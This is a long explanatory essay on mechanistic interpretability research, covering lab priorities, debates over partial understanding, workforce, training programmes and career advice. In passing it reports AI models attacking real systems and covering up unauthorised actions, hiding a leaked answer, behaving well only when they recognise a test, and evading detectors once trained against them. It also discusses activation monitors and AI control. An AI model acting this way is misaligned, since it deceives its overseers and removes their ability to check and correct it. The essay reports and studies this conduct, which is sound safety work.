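Anthropic's team had pursued full reverse engineering for longer than most. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's former focus as a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

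The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise from their training. It also studies models at several levels of abstraction, whereas the older programme started from the smallest components.

Lindsey attributes the change partly to the decline of written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. This makes it more urgent to improve monitors that read activations and to measure how well they work.

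Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances drove its decision, and Anthropic has to explain the findings to the public. The team also wants to predict how different kinds of training will affect a model's alignment.

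These are good reasons to want interpretability tools, though they don't show that the tools are ready. Interpretability added only weak evidence to one of the investigations Lindsey cites, the September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents.

The update brings Anthropic close to DeepMind's position. Both teams now choose much of their work for its use in safety, and both were influenced by models that had started to misbehave in ways worth studying. Neither team thinks a decomposition must be complete to be useful. The change may even suit Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting problems, since a better monitor could bring that goal closer without making the network much easier to reverse-engineer.

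DeepMind's team and Lindsey's group differ more in how they work. DeepMind's team likes to have a task in mind early on. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's group, then five people, starts from an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries features, probes and steering until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group has been unusually successful but doesn't expect most researchers to be able to copy it.

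The teams also seem to put different weight on reading a model's written reasoning. DeepMind made it one of the first things to try, while Anthropic cites its growing unreliability as part of the case for white-box tools. But the two statements are a year apart, and models changed a good deal in that time. In 2025 Google DeepMind was already warning that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and that future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

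### Whether partial understanding is enough

DeepMind's companion post explains why the team thinks it can do without a complete account. The team aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code of a monitoring system. Investigators need to find out whether it was scheming or confused, because scheming would call for an alarm and a thorough repair, while confusion would call for a much smaller fix. To settle this, they need evidence about that one event, but they don't have to prove that the model would never scheme.

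Partial tools can also support other safeguards. A probe that needs little compute can scan everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more resource-intensive investigation. The probe may make different mistakes from a monitor that reads text, so using both should catch more than either alone.

Defenders of the ambitious aim worry that if developers act on a detector's warnings by training the model against it, the model may learn to avoid detection. One of Gao's commenters argues that this limits how useful practical tools can be. With a deeper understanding, developers could correct the cause of a problem, and it might be harder for a model to hide from them. Google DeepMind partly agrees, stating that enough training pressure will break any method that uses a model's internals to influence what it learns. The idea that deeper understanding would hold up better is a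 guess, because nobody has it yet for a model large enough to test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that either kind of finding addresses the main problem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that people who learn that a moderately capable system is planning to kill them still don't know how to build a more capable one that isn't. By the same reasoning, knowing that a model links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin doesn't help a developer give it good goals.

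Even a pessimist could accept Google DeepMind's reply that people who want AI development to slow down or stop will need convincing evidence when a model does something alarming, and that investigating the model's internals could help provide it. Diagnosis has occasionally led to a repair as well, as when NLA descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. But that fault and its cause were simple. Nobody has yet used interpretability to find and remove a dangerous goal that arose by accident in a leading model, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the cases he cares about.

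Hendrycks and Hiskes complain that years of effort have produced little of practical value. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls this perception unfair and lists improvements that came from interpretability. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method for attributing a network's outputs. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Other work improved vision transformers and steering.

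The list is evidence against the charge that the field has been useless, but most of it concerns making AI more capable. The field has fewer safety successes, and many of them come from simple tools. The probes that screen requests to Gemini and the steering vectors used in Anthropic's audits are useful, and neither depends on a circuit diagram. Hendrycks and Hiskes can therefore cite these successes as support for top-down methods, while DeepMind can count them as successes for interpretability researchers, though not for reverse engineering.

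### How much time remains

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and the essay's dates suggest that interpretability could lose. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. One proposed remedy was to restrict chip exports to China, so that democracies could build a lead of a year or two and use some of it to work on interpretability. Even two years wouldn't close the gap between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2030. Anthropic's 2027 goal was therefore much more optimistic than its chief executive's bet, unless detecting "most" problems is much easier than building the full scanner.

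DeepMind's team is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but in December 2025 it considered arrival within two to five years likely enough to prefer research that would be useful by then. The team says it would want to check its work against reality often even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with good feedback moves faster. A longer timeline would weaken its case for urgency but not its objection to research without clear milestones.

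Time matters more to the ambitious side. A commenter who supports Gao considers a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

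AI could also speed up interpretability research, which makes these timetables hard to compare. Google DeepMind wants to develop interpretability agents now so that the field can keep up if other AI research accelerates. Agents could test far more neurons and circuits than people can, so a ten-year programme might take much less time. But the models would also be changing faster, and Gao's plan starts furthest behind them because it begins with GPT-1.

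## Who does the work and how newcomers enter

The companies that build leading models also employ many of the people who try to explain them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts staff at AI safety organisations, lists 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, the most of any organisation it classes under interpretability. Eight people wrote Google DeepMind's December 2025 case for pragmatic work. OpenAI researchers trained the SAE on GPT-4 and built the weight-sparse transformers.

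The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly evaluates models but also helps fund research on lie detectors, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey. According to the growth analysis, David Bau's group at Northeastern University has 12 people, Max Tegmark's group at MIT has five, Transluce has 15 and Goodfire has 29.

In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company, along with Transluce and the evaluators Apollo Research and METR. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Under OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz,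 who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the extra interpretability work but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke to the start-up several times over the summer, while staff were investigating how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

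### How many people, and how much money

The growth analysis estimates that technical AI safety had 620 full-time equivalent staff in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Its staff estimates are based on the websites of organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool. The ten organisations listed under interpretability account for 122 of the 620, or about a fifth.

That figure could be too high or too low. Each organisation gets a single category, so the interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and AISI all count under other categories, while everyone at Goodfire counts under interpretability. One commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, expects undercounting to be the bigger problem, because many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. The spreadsheet also lists Apart Research twice.

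The *Shallow review* instead counts people by line of research, estimating 100–200 for reverse engineering, 50–100 for SAEs and related methods, and 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability. Some people appear under more than one line (Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is listed under both SAEs and the comparison of fine-tuned models with their originals), so adding the estimates would count them more than once. The review's writers say they aren't specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. A few hundred people is a fair guess for 2025, leaving out students and academics who only occasionally publish on the subject. Neither source covers 2026.

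Funding is even harder to total. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* reported the round less than a year after the company's founding and named Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Interpretability news and trends* (2026). Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside companies. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), part of a call for grant proposals, included activation monitoring, toy models and interpretability benchmarks. Adding up funding rounds and grants doesn't give a total for the field, because Goodfire's investors are also paying for a commercial product and the big developers fund their teams from general research budgets.

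### What an outsider can work on

A beginner can run GPT-2 small on an ordinary computer and repeat most of the patching experiments on the John-and-Mary sentences. Larger open models need a rented GPU, sometimes only briefly, as with the activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Outsiders can use Gemma Scope 2 and Neuronpedia instead of training their own SAEs and running their own attribution graphs.

A few developers also publish their training data, which lets outsiders study where a model's behaviour came from. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit research institute, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models and data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the data behind their commercial models, so outsiders can't repeat that study on Claude or GPT-6.

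Outsiders also can't record a closed model's activations, patch them or steer with them. They can only send the model text and read its reply. When Anthropic reports what an early version of Mythos Preview represented while covering up a leaked answer, other researchers must either trust the measurement or look for something similar in an open model, as Nanda did with the Jacobian lens. Studying an open model can help check a general claim about how models store concepts, but not what happened in one incident.

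The embedded assessments give outside researchers slightly more access. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from training. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, although a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot is about the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the published terms don't mention activations.

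### Nanda's route into research

Neel Nanda wrote the best-known guide for people entering the field and last updated it in September 2025. It assumes some Python and introductory machine learning. Nanda mainly advises learning the bare minimum quickly and picking up the rest by doing research, because it's hard to know which papers matter before running experiments.

The first stage takes at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. The learner writes a small transformer from scratch, then learns to use activation patching, linear probes and existing SAEs, and to read the passages that most activate a feature. Nanda's test is whether the learner can code each technique on a model like GPT-2 small, with help if needed, and explain it correctly to a friend.

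One exercise is to build a steering vector for happiness:

1. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run them through GPT-2 small and record the residual stream at a middle layer, leaving out the first token, whose activations are often abnormally large.
3. Subtract the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones.
4. Add the result to the stream while the model continues some new prompts, trying several strengths.
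5. Ask another language model to rate how happy each continuation is.

If the ratings rise with the strength, the vector probably works. A careful learner would also have the second model rate fluency and try a random vector of the same length for comparison.

The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Nanda wants learners to practise exploring by running many quick experiments without needing a plan. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to pick another problem. Once a pattern appears, the learner should try to disprove it. Nanda warns that feeling convinced is very different from being right, and experienced researchers also confuse the two, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with SAE probes.

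Researchers then move on to longer projects, working in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they drop the project by default unless it looks really promising. Nanda also expects people to start writing up their work in public at this stage. A good paper or blog post is hard to fake, and hiring managers have little else to go on. Nanda has no PhD and thinks getting one is often a bad idea, though right for some people. The guide prepares people for independent research, which is often enough for a university group, but most company teams expect much stronger software engineering.

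### Which advice has dated

Nanda predicted that the guide's section on using language models would go out of date fast, and it has. The section recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro as a study aid, and the guide's default model for experiments is Qwen3, but both now have successors. The advice to avoid models built from "experts", because they need more and larger GPUs, still makes sense on a small budget. However, a learner who follows it will miss some important recent work, such as Goodfire's main measurements on neurons, which used such a model.

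The guide also predates natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and the return to neurons, so its account of the field is missing a year of developments. Its warning against small refinements to SAEs is less dated. Nanda called that work the tail end of a fad but still recommended using SAEs to explore behaviour nobody understands, as Anthropic does.

The biggest change is how much of the work AI can do. Nanda wrote that language models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts, and was already impressed that a trainee had taken only a day to build an agent for comparing models. Agents now describe neurons and label attribution graphs in bulk. The coding for a beginner's five-day project may take an afternoon. That leaves more time for deciding what to test and checking whether the agent's result is real, skills a beginner can't learn by having the agent do both.

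Some practical details are also out of date. The deadline for Nanda's training stream was in December 2025, and Open Philanthropy, which the guide suggests for early-career grants, is now called Coefficient Giving.

### Training programmes

Nanda advises newcomers to find a mentor, and several programmes exist largely to provide one. ARENA is more like a course, for people at an earlier stage. It runs for about five weeks in London and pays for travel, accommodation and meals, according to *Programs Directory*, a personal list of programmes. Participants learn the basics of deep learning, transformer interpretability, reinforcement learning and how to evaluate language models. The whole curriculum is free online, and Nanda's guide uses its chapter on building a transformer.

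SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time, usually remote research. Its *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026, on subjects from interpretability to screening orders for synthetic DNA.

MATS is a full-time programme of several months in which fellows typically write a paper and meet weekly with an experienced researcher. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* describes seven tracks for winter 2027. Interpretability belongs to the empirical track, alongside work such as red-teaming and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to). The track's mentors include Nanda and teams from Anthropic and AISI.

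The Anthropic Fellows Program began as six months of funded full-time research for 10–15 people, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program*, Longterm Wiki's summary of the original announcement. The program covers safety research in general. In one fellows' project that Anthropic describes, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Fellows also led the project that produced Anthropic's open library for attribution graphs. Goodfire has a fellowship specifically for interpretability.

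Most such programmes pay a stipend, cover costs or are free, and most say applicants need no PhD or previous machine-learning publications, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Applications for many of the coming winter's cohorts had closed by October, and cleverhack suggests filling in expression-of-interest forms between rounds.

Programs without formal requirements can still be competitive. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is a first-person account by an applicant with references from a red-teaming internship and from a professor whose supervision had led to a first-author conference paper. Nanda says that people new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months of joining the MATS stream. But Nanda had selected these people and then helped them, so a typical reader of the guide can't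 judge their own prospects from these results.

### What happens to the fellows

For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS and several in AI governance. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship. Among the 218 from MATS, 15% had done another fellowship before and 7% did one afterwards, so most people reach MATS without going through another of these programmes. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

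Clay also estimated the share of alumni still working in AI safety. It was high enough to surprise one commenter, and Clay replied that MATS's own analysis had found a similar share. About 4.5% of alumni were at frontier AI companies but outside the safety teams. Clay describes these estimates as quick and directional. They relied on AI tools to extract the data and on "eyeballing" whether a job counted as AI safety.

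Programmes' own figures have a different weakness if they come from alumni surveys. Suppose 60 of 100 former fellows reply and 48 of them work in the field. The programme can truthfully report that 80% of respondents work in the field, but if the 40 who didn't reply have all left, the real share is 48%. Alumni may also describe a borderline job as safety work because they took the fellowship to do safety work.

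Even a perfect record of people's jobs wouldn't show how much a fellowship had helped them, because programmes choose applicants who already look likely to succeed, and many of them might have found research jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare the later careers of applicants who only just got in with those of applicants who only just missed out. Clay lists this question among those the data set could help answer, along with how many alumni remain in the field after one, two or three years.

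Fellowship listings can also show which topics mentors want new researchers to work on. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected projects and mentor streams from the public pages of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for such positions with little success, treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

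Interpretability's share in a count like this depends heavily on how projects are labelled. One SPAR project aims to detect deception in a model's activations and stop the model before it acts. SPAR tags it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so it could count as a whole interpretability project or a third of one. SPAR also lists projects individually, while a mentor's stream at MATS may contain several, so the programme with the most listings doesn't necessarily train the most people.

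## Why career advisers recommend the field, and reasons for doubt

Much of the published advice to go into mechanistic interpretability comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Most of the rest comes from researchers who recruit for the field. Both groups tend to give the same reasons, some stronger than others.

### Who gives the advice

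The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, which publishes extensively on effective altruism, recommends technical AI safety research as a whole. It thinks this may be the best way for people who suit the work to have a social impact. Its career review, *AI safety technical research*, lists interpretability among several promising approaches and doesn't rank it above the others. The review's figures date from 2020 to 2023.

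Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics, published a profile of the field in February 2023. The profile, *Mechanistic interpretability*, presents the field to maths and computer science students as a source of good thesis problems. Neel Nanda wrote both this profile and the best-known guide for newcomers, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He also gave 80,000 Hours a two-part interview in September 2025.

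Earlier, when Nanda was finishing a maths degree at Cambridge and considering quantitative finance, 80,000 Hours had introduced Nanda to safety researchers and helped find an internship at Oxford. Nanda remembers leaving the advice call "kind of annoyed that they just kept telling me to do AI safety".

A student who reads the profile, the guide and the interview may therefore mistake one person's views for agreement among three sources. Those views also change as other people repeat them. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes that draw heavily on Nanda's writing, calls the field arguably one of the most neglected parts of AI safety, but Nanda thinks it attracts more than its share of the people entering AI safety.

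In a talk at Stanford in June 2026, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, recommended interpretability as part of a longer list. Using AI for science came first, followed by the study of AI models themselves, with interpretability as a kind of neuroscience for models, and then AI safety. The Chinese site Huxiu published an abridged version of the talk in October, under a headline about whether a PhD still makes sense if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within three years.

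Both researchers have a stake in the answer. Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind and selects trainees for MATS, and Sohl-Dickstein's employer hires interpretability researchers. Nanda admits in the guide to being "incredibly biased". But Nanda also tells some people to work on something else, and that advice is more convincing from a recruiter than praise for the field.

### Importance for safety

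The Effective Thesis profile gives the classic argument that researchers need to look inside a model because it can fake good behaviour for its supervisors. By September 2025 Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model wasn't deceiving anyone. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described going from a low chance that the field would be an enormous deal to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". Nanda now thought interpretability could help with cheap monitoring, better safety tests and working out what went wrong after an incident.

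Later work fits the smaller claim. Anthropic used features and steering to show that some of Claude's good behaviour in tests depended on Claude recognising that it was being tested, but interpretability added only weak evidence to the company's investigation of the 2026 security incidents. Someone who joins the field because of the 2023 argument is relying on a hope that its author has largely given up.

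The smaller claim is still a good reason to do the work if the student thinks advanced AI poses serious risks, but it doesn't show that interpretability reduces those risks more than other safety research does. 80,000 Hours regards technical safety research in general as only "moderately tractable", and says it is highly uncertain about that judgment.

### Neglected by whom

In his guide, Nanda estimates that 99% of machine-learning researchers neglect the field. Most of them, in Nanda's view, look only at a model's inputs and outputs and count a higher score as progress. The 99% figure is an impression rather than a count, but a few hundred interpretability researchers are certainly a tiny part of machine learning.

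Within AI safety, however, interpretability organisations employed about a fifth of technical staff in the 2025 count. Nanda expects too many people to choose the field because it is "a bit of a nerd snipe", a puzzle that technical people find hard to leave alone, and because it has better teaching materials than newer areas. Nanda named two promising areas with fewer ways for newcomers to start: AI control and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Nanda also worried that too few people seemed excited about making AI systems safe in the first place, for example through scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check.

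Interpretability is more neglected than ordinary machine learning, which is a reason to choose it, but some other safety topics are more neglected still. Nanda advises anyone who is "kind of indifferent" between safety topics to pick a less crowded one.

Nanda adds that people aren't interchangeable, and expects to be much less effective in any other field. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, wondered whether a 20-year-old could really suit interpretability but not AI control. Nanda had no trial data, and suggested that people try several areas and apply widely because they are bad at judging their own fit. The advice is sensible, but it weakens any claim that a student already knows interpretability is the right choice.

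### Cheap to start, hard to get hired

The claim that the field is cheap to enter is true of learning it, since a beginner can run small experiments in a free online notebook. Nanda says the useful maths is fluency in linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and vector calculus. Nanda has hardly ever used any other maths in the work, but sometimes meets mathematically inclined people who think they need a maths degree first.

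80,000 Hours warns that safety roles are very competitive and blames a shortage of managers. Nanda similarly says that mentors can supervise only so many people. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants. Easy entry to the field may increase the competition, since it lets more people apply without creating more places.

Bad work is also easy to publish in this field. *The Field at a Glance* warns of "slop", including wrong conclusions, fancy-looking tests and traps that can waste hundreds of hours. A hiring manager has to sort through it to find the good papers, so a careful project helps an applicant more than several quick ones.

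### How fast the feedback is

Nanda says short feedback loops are a large part of the field's appeal. A researcher can often run an experiment and see the result within minutes. In the second part of the interview with 80,000 Hours, though, Nanda said feedback is much slower for some skills than for others. A researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether code works. It can take days or weeks to learn whether an experiment was well designed, and months to learn whether the project was a good idea.

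Learning whether the conclusion was right can take even longer. A few years ago, Nanda supervised a paper on how tiny networks perform a mathematical task called group composition. It started from a complicated hypothesis, found evidence for it and reported that it was correct. A second paper found that the first had missed several important things. A third found gaps in both and offered a more rigorous account. "I think I believe the third paper," Nanda said, "but I'm not entirely sure."

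Those networks were far simpler than a language model. Fast feedback helps people learn to run experiments and keeps them motivated, but it can also quickly lead them to a convincing wrong answer.

### Skills that transfer

Nanda thinks even people struggling to get into any safety field can gain from learning some interpretability, because they pick up technical skills. One former trainee, Cody Rushing, moved to full-time work on AI control at Redwood Research. 80,000 Hours also points out that people who start in technical work may be able to move into AI governance later, and have well-paid alternatives if research doesn't work out.

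Interpretability projects often need only short, rough code in a notebook, so they give little practice at working in a huge codebase that hundreds of others are changing at the same time. AI companies also value that skill, and Nanda says it is much harder to learn outside a technology company. An excellent research record can make up for lacking it. Wiblin thought that seven of the roughly 50 people Nanda had supervised by September 2025 were doing important work at leading AI companies. Several more were in government or regulatory roles. Nanda had picked these people from a large pool, so most newcomers probably face worse odds.

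### Interest in the science

Some people enjoy the subject, and advisers take this seriously. Before joining Anthropic, Nanda spent a year on internships at three AI safety groups and "didn't massively enjoy any of them". Interpretability was the first research area that felt different to him.

One of Nanda's favourite results has little to do with safety. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues found chess positions that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't. They built lessons around the ideas AlphaZero was using, and the grandmasters, including former world champions, learned those ideas. Nanda knows of no other case of researchers teaching people a superhuman system's knowledge in this way.

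This reason depends least on forecasts. It is also the easiest to test, and Nanda suggests that a weekend project is a better guide than reading many papers. But someone who tries only interpretability may conclude that it is the best topic, a mistake Nanda describes as very easy to make.

### What employers say they need

Nanda named the big developers' interpretability teams, Goodfire, Transluce and several university groups as places to apply for jobs. Anthropic's interpretability team had about four people when Nanda joined and more than 25 by 2025. But part of the demand for researchers depends on investors' enthusiasm. Nanda was "baffled" that an interpretability start-up could raise $50 million before it had a product.

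Researchers may not be the hardest people for AI safety employers to find. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed this with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers impactful, many said their biggest shortage was in operations, which includes management, hiring and accounting. Todd also sees large gaps in communications and policy, and thinks people can move into such jobs in a couple of months without a background in AI. He says more technical researchers "would still be great", but no longer considers them the top priority.

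The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability, and MIT Technology Review chose mechanistic interpretability as one of its breakthrough technologies for 2026. Both are good evidence that interest in the field has spread beyond a small community. But students can't judge from either how many jobs there will be, and this kind of publicity attracts applicants faster than it attracts mentors.

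### Topics that go stale

The Effective Thesis profile is a good way to test how long research advice stays useful. In February 2023 it suggested five kinds of project: reverse-engineering tiny language models, finding circuits in GPT-2, studying superposition, analyzing networks trained on simple algorithms, and explaining image classifiers.

Two and a half years later, Nanda listed two of these as past fads. Nanda no longer recommended studying networks trained on simple algorithms, because researchers had already shown that some of them are interpretable and the details seemed unlikely to apply to real models. Nanda also thought that finding another circuit of attention heads was no longer enough for a good paper, but that the patching techniques used to find such circuits were still worth learning. A student who began a four-year PhD on either topic in 2023 would have been little more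 than halfway through when Nanda, its best-known advocate, called it a past fad.

Advice to avoid a topic can also become outdated. Researchers had mostly given up on single neurons before Transluce and Goodfire returned to them. Learning the methods is safer for a newcomer than specializing in any one topic. Activation patching, probes and careful controls have stayed in use while the popular topics changed several times, and students also need them to notice when a popular result is wrong.

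### If AI does the research

Long training makes sense only if it leads to a job, and a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave students reason to doubt that it will. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human team without AI.

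Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

The forecasters' record is a reason for caution about the date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they moved those forecasts sharply forward. New evidence can justify such a change, but a forecast that moves so far in one season, in either direction, is a poor basis for a five-year plan.

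Sohl-Dickstein's talk grew out of a conversation with a graduate student who expected AGI within three years but, a few minutes later, described plans to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and apply for professorships. Sohl-Dickstein thought these plans contradicted the forecast. Because a new model might beat two years of work from a single prompt, Sohl-Dickstein advises researchers to choose projects that benefit as AI improves, and to finish them quickly. Sohl-Dickstein expects a period in which one person directing a team of AI agents can do years of work in a week, followed by one in which people contribute less and less.

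In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), Phillip Isola, who runs a lab at MIT, defends slow training. He argues that becoming an expert will take nearly as long as it always has, because the limit is the human brain and not the technology. He expects society to still want people who deeply understand each part of a system, perhaps most of all if AI becomes smarter than they are. He also argues that students can adapt during a five-year PhD, because their job is to work at the edge of what is known, even as that edge moves.

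The point about expertise applies well to interpretability, since someone has to judge whether an AI system's explanation of another AI system is true. But society may want human experts without paying for many of them. On money, Isola says an AI student is "in about as good a position as anyone", which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't predict whether there will be jobs. Like the field's other advisers, Isola also has an interest in attracting newcomers, since a university lab needs PhD students.

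The disagreement is smaller in practice, because nobody has to finish a PhD. Nanda sees a PhD as a place to learn and thinks students should leave once they have a better offer. Joshua Engels, who led the work on how models arrange the days of the week in a circle, left a PhD a few years early to join Nanda's team. Nanda also thinks a PhD can be better training for people who want to set their own research agenda, since students often have more freedom than employees. The supervisor's quality matters more than the choice between university and industry, and Nanda suggests privately asking a supervisor's current students what they would change.

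A student who can leave a five-year PhD after two years is risking much less than it seems, but a plan that succeeds only if it leads to a professorship in the late 2030s is very risky. Nanda's self-taught route covers the basics and some first small projects in about two months, so a newcomer would lose little time even if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

### Whether to work at a frontier lab

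Some safety researchers have started to leave the companies that most want interpretability researchers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, planning to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. Benton doesn't single out Anthropic, and thinks it has avoided a more severe incident partly through luck.

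In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of the linear probe, published an open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio writes that for years he believed any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, a way to keep doing work he loved.

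Nanda had made the case for working inside AI companies a year earlier, before the 2026 incidents. A company will use a safety technique only if it solves a problem the company cares about, does little damage to performance, costs little to run and is easy to add to existing software. Staff can check all of this on the real system. Academic papers often don't even report a monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary users. Nanda also wants every company that builds leading models to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders think about risk.

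Nanda doesn't claim that joining a company is enough to make it safer. Most safety staff at Google DeepMind contribute by doing research that helps a few senior colleagues argue for changes. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, is more pessimistic about technical people who hope to steer a company's decisions, because they spend their days on research and may lack the political skills.

They disagree most sharply about safety research that also improves the product. Nanda thinks that safety work which doesn't improve a model's abilities at all is "probably bad safety work", since the goal is a model that does what people want. He judges the work by whether it helps safety more than it helps everything else. For someone who shares Benton's worry about the race, a technique that improves the product may also help the company go faster. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the race is,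 which interpretability research can't settle.

Interpretability researchers lose more by leaving an AI company than many other employees do, and much more than policy analysts, because only employees can examine the activations of most leading models. But most students don't have to decide yet whether to join one. They can learn the methods on open models, and the skills are useful at Transluce or a university as well as at Anthropic. The choice becomes pressing for people who already have an offer. They have reason to be wary of such a convenient argument for accepting, as Bengio's letter suggests, and can ask what the job would let them do that they couldn't do elsewhere.

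### Which students the advice suits

The case for entering the field is strongest for people who can already program, know some linear algebra and have enjoyed a few small projects enough to want to do more. It helps to like looking for flaws in ideas, because many ideas in this field fail when tested. A software engineer or physics student with a few free months can try the work at little risk, as can a machine learning PhD student whose supervisor allows a change of topic. If it goes badly, they will have lost a few months but gained skills that other safety teams can use.

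The case for interpretability is weaker for a student who wants to reduce the risks from AI and has no strong preference about how. That student should look at AI control or scalable oversight first. A good organiser or writer may be more useful in operations, communications or policy, and could start sooner. A student considering a second degree in pure maths to prepare for interpretability almost certainly shouldn't take one.

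The advice is least suited to people who need security. Someone who would have to borrow heavily, or give up a stable career before trying a project, would be betting on a small job market while forecasters keep revising their estimates of how long human researchers will be needed.
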